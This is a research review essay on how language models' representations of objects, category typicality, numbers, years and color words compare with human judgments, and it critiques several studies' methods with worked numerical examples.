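THINGS is a database of 1,854 common objects, such as almonds and satellites. In an earlier experiment, 12,340 online participants did the odd-one-out task with photographs of these objects and gave 4.7 million usable answers. This is 0.44% of the answers needed to cover all 1.06 billion possible triplets, but it is enough to estimate the rest.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triplets to two models from 2023. GPT-3.5, which could not process pictures, received each object's name and a short description from a source such as Wikipedia, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

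To analyze the choices, the researchers gave each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. Two objects count as similar if both have high numbers in the same positions. If x<sub>i</sub> is the list for object i, the similarity of i and j is x<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The predicted probability that a subject keeps i and j together and rejects k is

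exp(x<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(x<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>) + exp(x<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>k</sub>) + exp(x<sub>j</sub>·x<sub>k</sub>)]

A program adjusts all the numbers until these probabilities fit the actual choices as well as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero. Each position in the list then acts as a dimension. Researchers work out what a dimension stands for by looking at the objects with the highest numbers in that position, so if those objects are all animals, it is an animal dimension.

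*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions found from people's choices, starting with "metallic or artificial", food, animals and textiles. Several are colors, such as white, red and black, and others are shapes, such as "tubular" and "long or thin". The models also have 66 dimensions, but only because Du and colleagues kept that many to match the human number. For both people and models, predictions had stopped improving at about 60 dimensions.

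| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices by the same subjects that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

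Guessing would predict 33.3% of the choices. For the category test, the researchers took 1,112 objects from 18 categories, such as tools and vehicles, and assigned each one to the category whose average position was closest to its own. Guessing would get about 10% right.

Ten of the authors proposed labels for the models' dimensions after looking at the top objects. The labels probably mean something, because the researchers could not interpret any of the dimensions they derived from random numbers. They needed this check because people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures. The last row is more important for the comparison with people, but its standard is lenient, since a model's dimension counts as matching a human one if the two correlate at more than 0.4.

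GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, for wild animals and livestock, and for fruits and vegetables. Du and colleagues point out that people know these distinctions too, but may combine them under food or animals when they judge similarity. People also used more dimensions per object. Reproducing nearly all of the predictive accuracy took 7 to 13 dimensions for people, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

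GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for color or shape, partly because the experiment gave it different information than it gave people. People saw a photograph of a particular umbrella, for example, while GPT-3.5 received a general description of umbrellas, which cannot give the color of the one in the photograph. Du and colleagues say that descriptions of the actual photographs bring a model's choices closer to people's. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

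Both models are old by December 2026 standards. The researchers also tried a 2023 version of GPT-4 but could afford only 2,171 triplets. Notable differences from people remained.

### Choices and embeddings

The similarities implied by a model's choices may differ from those in its embeddings. Du and colleagues could not examine the embeddings of GPT-3.5 or Gemini, so they compared the two in open models, using 48 objects. For Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, the similarities from its choices correlated with human ones at 0.51, and those from its embeddings at 0.49. But the two sets of model similarities correlated with each other at only 0.55, so they matched the human similarities in partly different ways.

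The task used to measure similarity also matters. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used triplet judgments and feature lists to make separate estimates of how the same 30 concepts relate to one another. It concluded that such estimates agree in people but not in language models. If that still holds, the 66 dimensions partly describe how a model approaches the odd-one-out task, not a fixed similarity space that it uses for every task.

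Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, computed similarities directly from the internal activations of Llama 3 70B, a 2024 base model trained only on text. They showed it several definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new definition, and recorded its activations when it was about to produce the word. A single embedding of a word such as "bat" would mix its several meanings together, and this method avoids that.

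The researchers used these numbers to predict people's choices on the THINGS triplets. They got 52.4% right, compared with 43.5% for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding. The highest possible score was about 67.7%, because people don't always make the same choice. The model did worst where people had chosen by color or texture. It did better at assigning objects to categories, with 90.6% correct.

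Human text was therefore enough to give Llama 3 70B's internal representations much of the human arrangement of objects. The definitions helped, though, because a definition of a robin will probably contain the word "bird", which makes the category easy to recover.

### Comparisons with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain activity, using recordings from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs of natural scenes in a brain scanner. To score the scenes on these dimensions, the researchers used CLIP, the model trained on pictures paired with captions. They first learned to predict an object's 66 numbers from CLIP's representation of that object, and then used the same formulas to score the scenes. GPT-3.5 and Gemini never processed the photographs.

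In a comparison of similarity tables, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. In predicting activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's dimensions reached 90% of the human dimensions' score, and Gemini's nearly equaled it. Some of the best matches were in regions that respond especially to faces, bodies and places.

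All the information about what was in the scenes came from CLIP, which explains how a text-only model without color or shape dimensions could reach 90%. The models' choices determined only which aspects of that information counted. Gemini's choices do seem to matter, because its dimensions matched the face, body and place regions better than dimensions derived from CLIP alone. GPT-3.5's dimensions matched those regions less well than Gemini's.

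Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, without an image model. They used Llama 3 70B's representations of the objects' definitions to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked in many brain areas, including the visual cortex. Dimensions derived from human choices predicted activity better in the areas that handle the first stages of vision. This fits the triplet results, in which color and texture caused the most errors.

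### Consistency is not agreement

A model's dimensions come out much the same each time and predict its new choices, which Du and colleagues present as evidence of structure. Huynh (2026) argues in *Consistency Without Alignment* that such consistency does not show that a model is responding to what the experimenter wants to measure.

Huynh tested seven open models with a game. The model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must send one of six phrases about size to help a partner pick it out from 100 possible pairs. "About the size of a football" describes this pair best, but so many objects are that size that "about the size of a chicken egg" identifies the pair better.

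Huynh scored each model's choices in three ways, which gave 21 results. In all 21, the model's choices depended on the secret pair, not just on a general preference for certain phrases. But in eight of them, the test did not show that the chosen phrases identified the pair any better than random choices would. Across the 21 results, how strongly a model responded to the pair correlated only weakly (0.30) with how far its performance was from random.

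This is only a weak challenge to Du and colleagues. The game requires a model to anticipate a partner's guesses, and a model could fail at that even if it judges similarity much as people do. The main analysis used only 125 items, and the largest models had about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The best of them scored close to a player who always sends the most accurate description. Huynh has not yet tested people, who might also do poorly.

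Huynh's general point is that consistency means little without an independent standard. Du and colleagues provide one by comparing the models with human choices. The warning therefore applies to the stability of the dimensions and the predictions of each model's own choices, but not to the 31 and 42 dimensions that match human ones.

### Robins and penguins

People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider the robin a better example. Psychologists call this typicality. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) describes Eleanor Rosch's classic 1975 study, in which 209 English speakers rated 565 items in ten categories, from 1 for the best examples to 7 for the worst.

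Judging typicality takes more than knowing which things belong to a category. A penguin is biologically as much a bird as a robin is, but people consider it a poorer example. This may be because penguins lack features that most birds have, such as flight, a difference any learner could discover from facts about birds. People may also be influenced by which birds they see and talk about, in which case typicality would depend partly on human experience.

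People's ratings also vary. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) compared Rosch's American ratings with British ones from 2005. Within a category, Rosch's ratings had an average correlation of 0.66 with those of young British adults and 0.57 with those of older ones. The two British groups' ratings correlated at 0.86. A model that correlated with Rosch's ratings at 0.6 would therefore be about as close to them as the British raters were thirty years later.

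In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, using Rosch's data and two similar studies from the 1970s. They needed access to embeddings, so they used only open models, from older ones such as BERT to Qwen2.5 and Phi-4, both from 2024.

The researchers first asked whether the models' embeddings fall into human categories. They grouped the items with k-means, a standard method in which the user chooses the number of groups and the program places a center for each. The program assigns every item to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its items, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The researchers then compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match only by chance.

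The models scored about 0.55 on average, each at its best layer. BERT scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods similar to FastText, came close to the newer models. Models can therefore learn most of what this test measures from simple patterns of word use, as Abdou and colleagues found for colors. Across saved versions of OLMo 7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly.

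The size of these scores is somewhat uncertain. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the embeddings at the models' input, but their detailed table for the same embeddings has no score above 0.29, and all the scores for Llama 3.1 70B are below 0.04. They do not explain the difference.

Shani and colleagues also translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. In these languages, larger models recovered the categories better than smaller ones, which was not true in English. They think the smaller models had not learned from enough text in the other languages. This fits the copying explanation, though any learner would do worse with less data.

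### Typicality in embeddings and in answers

Shani and colleagues measured typicality by how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlated the results with people's ratings. (Their table captions instead describe closeness to the center of a group.) For most models that predict the next word, the correlations were below 0.2. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three sets of ratings, BERT between 0.25 and 0.38, and Word2Vec between 0.35 and 0.44.

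These numbers come from the input embeddings, which a large chatbot-style model then changes in dozens of layers. Word2Vec has no further layers, so everything it learns about a word must go into that word's embedding. In addition, Llama splits the average item into about two tokens, so its embedding for an item is often an average of word fragments.

Shani and colleagues also tested the layer that best recovered categories, where the match with typicality was usually even weaker. BERT's correlations fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. A layer that separates birds from fruit well may do so partly by placing all birds close together, which would leave less room for differences between robins and penguins. But the researchers did not look for the layer that best matched typicality.

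In Shani and colleagues' tests, the input embeddings of Llama 3 70B correlated with typicality at only about 0.15. Xu, Zhang and colleagues got much better results from the same model when they used the definition-based representations to estimate how people rate the members of a category on a feature, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. Speed is different from typicality, but the model clearly has detailed information about differences within a category. The weak correlations therefore show that the distance between word embeddings is a poor measure of typicality in such models, but not that the models lack the information.

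Another approach uses the probabilities that a model gives to sentences. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz measured how much probability a model gave to a category name, such as "bird", after different items, such as "robin". For large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, the correlation with Rosch's ratings reached 0.40.

A problem with this method is that people rarely write what everyone knows, such as "A sparrow is a bird." *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) measured models' certainty about such sentences. Models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, were more certain about typical items, as people are. Models that predict the next word were less certain about them. The study suggests that this is because people don't usually say such things. If so, a next-word model can give the sparrow sentence a low probability because it has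 learned how people write, even if it treats sparrows as excellent examples of birds.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used the method in Italian, with narrower categories. Researchers gave models two sentences, each stating that a different item was a type of the same thing, and checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the more typical item. Here, an item counted as typical if it came readily to people's minds. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost 20% more accurate when the two items differed greatly in typicality than when they were close.

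The simplest method is to ask a model how typical something is of a category. *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* (2023) had GPT-4 rate how typical books were of mystery or romance, based on their descriptions, and compared its ratings with the average human ratings of the same descriptions. The correlation was above 0.90 for both genres.

That figure is inflated because some of the books did not belong to the genre, just as mixing fruit and gems in one list inflates the correlation for that list. Comparing a typical mystery with an atypical one is more like comparing a robin with a penguin, since both belong to the category. Among books that belonged to the genre, the correlation was still above 0.70.

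| Model | How researchers measured typicality | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Closeness of input embeddings | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| BERT | Closeness of input embeddings | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Word2Vec | Closeness of embeddings | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| RoBERTa and GPT-2 | Probability of the category name | Up to 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | Ratings on request, for books within a genre | Above 0.70 |
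| British people in 2005 | Ratings on request, compared with Rosch's | 0.57 to 0.66 |

The rows use different items and models, so they can't be ranked precisely. GPT-4 also read a full description of each book, whereas the embedding tests used single words. Even so, GPT-4's result makes it hard to conclude from weak correlations in embeddings that language models cannot judge typicality. As with abstract words, the results depend heavily on how researchers test the models.

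### Do models compress better than people?

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their data. They argue that models compress concepts aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but support flexible reasoning. Their evidence is a score, for which lower is better:

L = I(X;C) + β · (1/N) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i in c</sub> ‖e<sub>i</sub> − ē<sub>c</sub>‖²

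The first part, I(X;C), is the complexity of a grouping. It measures how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. If N items fall into groups of sizes n<sub>c</sub>, the complexity is log₂N − (1/N) Σ n<sub>c</sub> log₂n<sub>c</sub>. For eight items, the complexity is 0 bits with one group, 1 bit with two groups of four, and 3 bits with eight groups of one.

The second part, the distortion, measures how spread out the groups are. It is the average squared distance between the embedding e<sub>i</sub> of an item i and the average embedding ē<sub>c</sub> of its group. The researchers set β, the weight on the distortion, to 1.

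Broader groups have lower complexity but higher distortion, so a good score requires balancing the two. K-means clusters of the models' embeddings scored better than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models are more efficient.

But they measured the distortion of both groupings in the model's embeddings, and k-means works by reducing that distortion. Each time it reassigns the items or moves the centers, the average squared distance between items and their centers falls or stays the same. People did not form the human categories to minimize distances in Llama's embeddings.

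In an invented example, a model and people each arrange six animals along a line. The two arrangements differ only in the positions of bats and penguins, because the model places bats near songbirds and penguins near fish.

| Animal | Position for the model | Position for people |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 |
| Bat | 2 | 8 |
| Penguin | 8 | 2 |
| Salmon | 9 | 9 |
| Trout | 10 | 10 |

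In the model's positions, k-means would put the robin, sparrow and bat in one group and the penguin, salmon and trout in the other. People would separate the birds from the rest. Both groupings have two groups of three, so their complexity is 1 bit. Adding the distortion gives these scores:

| Grouping | Score with the model's positions | Score with people's positions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's groups | 1.67 | 13.67 |
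| People's groups | 13.67 | 1.67 |

The model looks far more efficient than people if we use its positions, but the result reverses if we use people's positions. Neither is better at compression. The scores show only that the two disagree about bats and penguins, which the comparison of categories had already measured.

In Rosch's 1975 data, it is almost impossible for the human categories to beat the k-means clusters by having lower complexity when the number of groups is the same. Her ten categories have roughly 40 to 60 members each, and because these sizes are nearly equal, their complexity is close to the maximum for ten groups, log₂10 or about 3.32 bits. Any other division into ten groups can be more complex by at most about 0.02 bits, so the human categories could win only if k-means failed to reduce the distortion by that much. K-means can get stuck on a poor solution, but starting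 it from the human categories would guarantee a distortion no higher than theirs.

Shani and colleagues do not answer this objection. They describe their measures as a "quantitative, interpretable proxy" and acknowledge limits such as the focus on English and on text. They vary β to compare models with one another, but this does not change where the distances come from. Their finding that human categories are more internally varied has the same weakness, because k-means is designed to find compact groups in the model's own space.

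The score also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If every number in a model's embeddings were ten times larger, the cosines between words would stay the same, but the distortion would be a hundred times larger. Comparing the scores of different models therefore requires putting their embeddings on a common scale, a step the paper does not describe.

Among 13 instruction-tuned models, the score had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. Shani and colleagues take this to suggest that people's apparent inefficiency serves flexible thinking. But they did not test whether human categories help people think more flexibly, and a score that measured nothing important would probably also show no correlation with MMLU.

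A fairer comparison would also measure distortion in a human similarity space. The 66 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices could provide that space for everyday objects. If the models' groups still scored better in that space, the claim about compression would be much stronger. Human color-naming categories are near-optimal on a related measure of efficiency, according to Imel and Zaslavsky's *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*.

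## Numbers grouped by their digits

The number 331 is closer in value to 357 than to 231, but as a string of characters it is closer to 231, because only one digit differs. The studies of colors and objects mostly tested whether models group things as people do. Numbers raise the opposite possibility, that models group things people would keep apart.

### Two yardsticks

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale of 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The prompt asked how similar "the two numbers" were but did not say in what respect.

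The researchers compared the ratings with two yardsticks. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a character) that turns one string into another. Turning 200 into 100 takes one change, and turning 9 into 10 takes two. The other yardstick is numerical and uses logarithms, because people distinguish large quantities less finely than small ones:

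d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

The distance between two numbers is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger, apart from a tiny correction that lets the formula handle zero. It is therefore 0.5 between 10 and 20 but about 0.02 between 500 and 510.

The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each measure explains, averaged over the six models. In two of the three conditions, the prompt had the numbers written as int(331) or str(331), which is how programmers mark a value as a whole number or as text.

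| Prompt | Both yardsticks | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| Marked as integers | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| Marked as text | 62% | 41% | 31% |

For plain numbers, the separate shares for numerical distance and edit distance add up to more than 73% because the two measures overlap, since numbers of similar size often share their first digits. Adding edit distance to numerical distance raised the total from 61% to 73%, so the digits explain about 12 percentage points that size does not. Labeling the numbers as integers or text shifted the ratings in the expected direction, but both measures still influenced the ratings under either label.

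The researchers also gave GPT-4o and the two Llama models the same quantities in base 4 and base 8, where 331 becomes 11023 and 513. A model can match digits in any base, but judging size is harder in an unfamiliar one. In base 4, edit distance became a better predictor than numerical distance for the two larger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share for edit distance rose from 11% to 37%, while the share for numerical distance fell from 78% to 34%. For GPT-4o, edit distance rose from 36% to 43% and numerical distance fell from 43% to 30%.

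Both kinds of similarity are also present inside the smaller Llama model. Simple linear formulas could estimate the numerical distance between two numbers from the model's internal activity (a correlation of 0.92 with the true distance), as well as their edit distance (0.65). The two estimates were partly mixed, since the estimate of numerical distance had a correlation of 0.39 with edit distance, higher than the 0.27 between the two true distances.

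### Choosing a test tube

The question didn't specify a kind of similarity, so rating 331 and 231 as similar is not a mistake. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with a right answer. The model must choose which of two test tubes is more similar to a required concentration of a compound, say 331 parts per million. The researchers chose the options so that each measure ranks a different tube as more similar. The table shows both measures as similarities, where 1 means identical.

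| Option | Difference from 331 | Digits changed | Numerical similarity | String similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 100 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 357 | 26 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The right answer is 357, but a model that matches digits would choose 231. The researchers tried 6,474 such triplets and 9,995 more with five-digit numbers. In one five-digit triplet, the target is 25337, and the options are 15337, which is 10,000 away, and 26886, which is 1,549 away.

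| Model | Wrong answers, three digits | Wrong answers, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

The other three models fell between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the errors may not come from matching digits. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the smallest model's 47% could be close to guessing. In some triplets, the two options were also almost equally far from the target. If the target is 999, for example, the options could be 899 and 911, which are 100 and 88 away. The study has no comparison triplets in which neither option shares more digits with the target, so there is no way to tell how often the models would have chosen wrong anyway.

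The size of the digit effect in a model's ratings did not predict its errors. Edit distance explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. GPT-4o could evidently ignore how similar the digits were when the task required a quantity.

### Where the digit effect comes from

This is probably because text uses the same digits for both quantities and names. The number 911 is a quantity in a price or a population, but as the American emergency number it is a name, and 912 is no closer to it in meaning than 411 is. Marjieh and colleagues compare this to a word with two meanings. A model that learns to predict both kinds of text needs to keep track of a number's digits as well as its size.

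How models learn which numbers share digits is less obvious. The researchers say they chose the range from 0 to 999 because each of these numbers is a single token in all six models. If so, 231 and 331 are separate entries in the model's vocabulary, and nothing in the input shows that they have two digits in common. The model would have to learn this from how people use the numbers, perhaps in lists and arithmetic.

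One possible mechanism comes from *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), which reports that models encode numbers in wave-like patterns. A wave that repeated every ten numbers, for example, would give 231 and 331 the same value, so numbers with the same last digit would be partly alike. Number embeddings also had more similar structures across different models than randomly chosen pieces of words did. (Number sequences can even pass one model's preferences to another, as a later section describes.)

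Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined the points where numbers gain a digit. The study measured distances between the internal representations of numbers within each of six small open models from 2024, using sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli compared two accounts of these distances. One used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the other added a fixed amount whenever one number had more digits than the other.

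The second account fitted better in every model and at every layer in the main analysis. The added amount raised the correlation with the models' distances by 0.02 to 0.09 at the border between 9 and 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 between 99 and 100. An added amount at 15, where the number of digits does not change, did not help, and at 150 it helped by at most 0.04. The jump was about as large in a base model as in its instruction-tuned version, so post-training did not create it.

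Tokenization doesn't fully explain this jump. Four of the models split 10 into more tokens than 9, but the two Llama models use one token for each and still showed the jump. At 100, their jumps were larger than those of three of the other four models. Cacioli also tested temperatures and found no jump at about 22°C, the study's border between cold and hot, but this comparison is weak because people don't agree on an exact temperature at which hot begins.

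Only two of the five instruction-tuned models, Gemma and Qwen, changed their answers near 10 when asked whether a number had one digit or two. The other three may have failed partly because some of them favored one answer option regardless of the number. Still, these models' representations separate numbers by length even when their answers do not, which fits the earlier distinction between organizing and reporting.

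Digits also affect the numbers that models produce. Small digits are more common than large ones at the start of many real-world numbers, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open models on problems whose correct answers contained all digits equally often. Mistral 7B consistently produced too many small digits, which the study links to how often each digit appears in training text.

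### Do people do the same?

Marjieh and colleagues did not test people, so their results alone cannot show that the digit effect is specific to models. People also show a digit effect in number line experiments, where they mark a number's position on a line with only its ends labeled, such as 0 and 1000. The numbers 599 and 601 should go in almost the same place, but in *Number line estimation and standardized test performance* people put such pairs about 20 units too far apart on average. The effect appeared in 87% of participants. It did not appear for pairs such as 147 and 151, which have the same first digit.

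The effect is weaker on a line from 0 to 100. *Modeling the left digit effect in adult number line estimation* (Patalano, Kayton and Barth, 2023) analyzed the answers of 59 adults and found that they placed pairs such as 49 and 51 an average of 0.76 units too far apart. They placed pairs on either side of a number ending in five, such as 24 and 26, slightly too close together. Later digits also matter, since adults in *Left digit bias in children's and adults' paper-and-pencil number line estimation* clearly distinguished 802 from 899.

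People, too, process numbers partly by the shapes of their digits. *Arabic digits and spoken number words* describes experiments by Cohen in which people judged whether digits were the same or different. How alike the digits looked predicted response times better than how close they were in value. According to *Further insights into the operation of the Chinese number system*, physical similarity affects people's speed even when they are judging which of two numbers is larger.

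But the human effect on the number line depends on the first digit, which contributes most to a number's size, so it would push 331 away from 231 and towards 357, the right test tube. Edit distance counts every digit equally, so the last two digits, which 331 and 231 share, outweigh the first. People and models may both be influenced by digits and still group numbers differently.

People's similarity ratings would be the best comparison, but the available ones cover only small numbers. Murphy, Rogers and colleagues, in *Beyond Magnitude*, asked people which of two digits was more like a third. Undergraduates mostly judged by size, while graduate students in mathematics and computer science relied more on whether the digits were odd or even. Jansen, Foushee and Griffiths (2018), in *A new similarity measure to reveal individual differences*, had 84 adults rate all pairs of 20 numbers between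 4 and 29. Size and evenness again affected the ratings, in proportions that varied from person to person. Neither study tested whether sharing a last digit made numbers seem alike.

A person who is asked an open question about 331 and 231 might well notice the shared digits. Researchers would need to give people the same pairs and question before calling the grouping model-specific. The evidence so far makes it a good candidate for a model-specific grouping, particularly in the test tube task, where most people would presumably see that 26 is less than 100.

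### Which years are alike

When four-digit numbers are presented as years, models show a pattern that looks more human. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models rate the similarity of all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to rate years near the present as less similar to each other, and years far from it, past or future, as more similar.

To measure this, the researchers added a third yardstick, which takes the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, the distance between them is

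d(i, j) = |log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||

If the years are on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added. The years 2015 and 2020 are 10 and 5 years from 2025, which gives a distance of 0.69. The years 1615 and 1620 are 410 and 405 years away, which gives only 0.01. Each yardstick alone explained the following shares of the variation in some of the models' ratings:

| Model | Logarithms of the years | Edit distance | Logarithms of distance from 2025 |
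|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 40% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 30% | 31% |

The yardstick centered on 2025 best fitted the ratings of six of the 12 models. Edit distance best fitted those of two, so digits still mattered when the prompt called the numbers years. The study did not combine the yardsticks, and years close together often share three digits, so it is unclear how much time and spelling each contributed. GPT-4o's ratings also fitted the 2025 yardstick best when the prompt called the same values numbers, perhaps because the model still treated them as years.

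Li and colleagues call the pattern human-like because it resembles the Weber–Fechner law, under which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. They did not ask people to rate the years, and they fixed the center at 2025 rather than fitting it to each model. A separate estimate, based on where neighboring years seemed most different, gave 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B.

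Human text is a plausible source of the pattern. Years in the distant past and future also lay close together in the embeddings from three models built for purposes such as search. The researchers suggest that future years look especially alike because people have written little about what sets them apart. The year 2025 is special to people who were writing around then, not because of anything in the structure of time, so this grouping is natural only relative to those people.

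### Newer models

None of these studies tested a model from 2026. Cacioli published that year but used models from 2024, and Marjieh and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for future research. A model that first calculates the two differences should have no trouble with the test tubes, and GPT-4o rarely failed even without that step. Similarity ratings are harder to predict. GPT-4o's ratings showed a strong digit effect even though its choices were nearly perfect, so better arithmetic may not remove the effect from a model's ratings.

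## Invented color words passed from model to model

GPT-4's Russian color names show that models can copy human categories from text, but not whether models also share the learning biases that shaped those categories. To find out, Imel and Zaslavsky gave models made-up color words that no one had written about, and used each model's answers to teach the next learner in a chain. They drew on a theory of what makes a color vocabulary good and on a mathematical result about where such chains end.

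### Trading complexity for accuracy

More color words make a language more precise but harder to learn. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argued that real languages balance precision and ease of learning nearly as well as possible. They measured this with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing information while keeping the part that matters.

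In their model, a speaker sees a color and wants to tell a listener about it. Perception is imprecise, so the speaker's meaning M is a cloud of similar colors, centered on the one they saw in the CIELAB color space. The speaker chooses a word W, and the listener uses it to work out the actual color U. The best vocabularies minimize

F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

The first term, I(M;W), is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits of information a word carries about the speaker's meaning. I(W;U) is its accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the actual color. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

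Suppose the only colors are crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt, all equally common. A speaker who sees one is 80% sure which it is and thinks there is a 20% chance it is the other shade of red or blue. With β at 1.1, four possible vocabularies score as follows, where lower is better.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
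| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 | 0.59 |

A vocabulary that groups crimson with navy is as complex as one that groups the reds together, but it gives the listener much less information. Four words are better than two only if β is above about 3.6, because speakers are often unsure which shade they saw.

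Each level of complexity has a highest possible accuracy, and these limits form a curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the curve with English and with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 color chips. All the languages lay close to the curve. Their fitted values of β were only slightly above 1, and small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages.

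The researchers also checked that not every reasonable vocabulary scores well under the theory. They shifted each language's categories around the color circle, so that the word for red might cover oranges instead. They found that 93% of the real languages scored better than all 39 of their shifted versions. The theory makes one clear mistake. It predicts that yellow gets its own word before black, white and red do, but the surveyed languages with the fewest color words have no dominant yellow category.

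A model's color words can be efficient without resembling people's. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing category centers at random and letting each word apply mostly to colors near its center. All 800 lay near the curve, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, but 38% of them did not closely resemble any language in the survey.

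### Where a chain of learners ends

In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out how such a chain changes a language. They assumed that all learners have the same prior, the probability they give each possible language before seeing any examples. Each learner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

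Take two languages, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Each has its own signal, which its speakers produce 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they produce the other language's signal by mistake. A learner hears one signal and calculates the probability that the speaker's language is A:

After A's signal: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973

After B's signal: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308

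Someone who learns from a speaker of A therefore ends up with A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or about 0.906. Someone who learns from a speaker of B switches to A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. Repeating this calculation gives the probability that a later learner speaks A:

| Learners so far | Chain began with A | Chain began with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
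| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

Both chains settle at 0.8, the prior. At that point, switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains settle at the prior with any number of languages and any amount of data, as long as a chain can get from every language to every other. The influence of the starting language fades after the first few learners, but every learner uses the prior.

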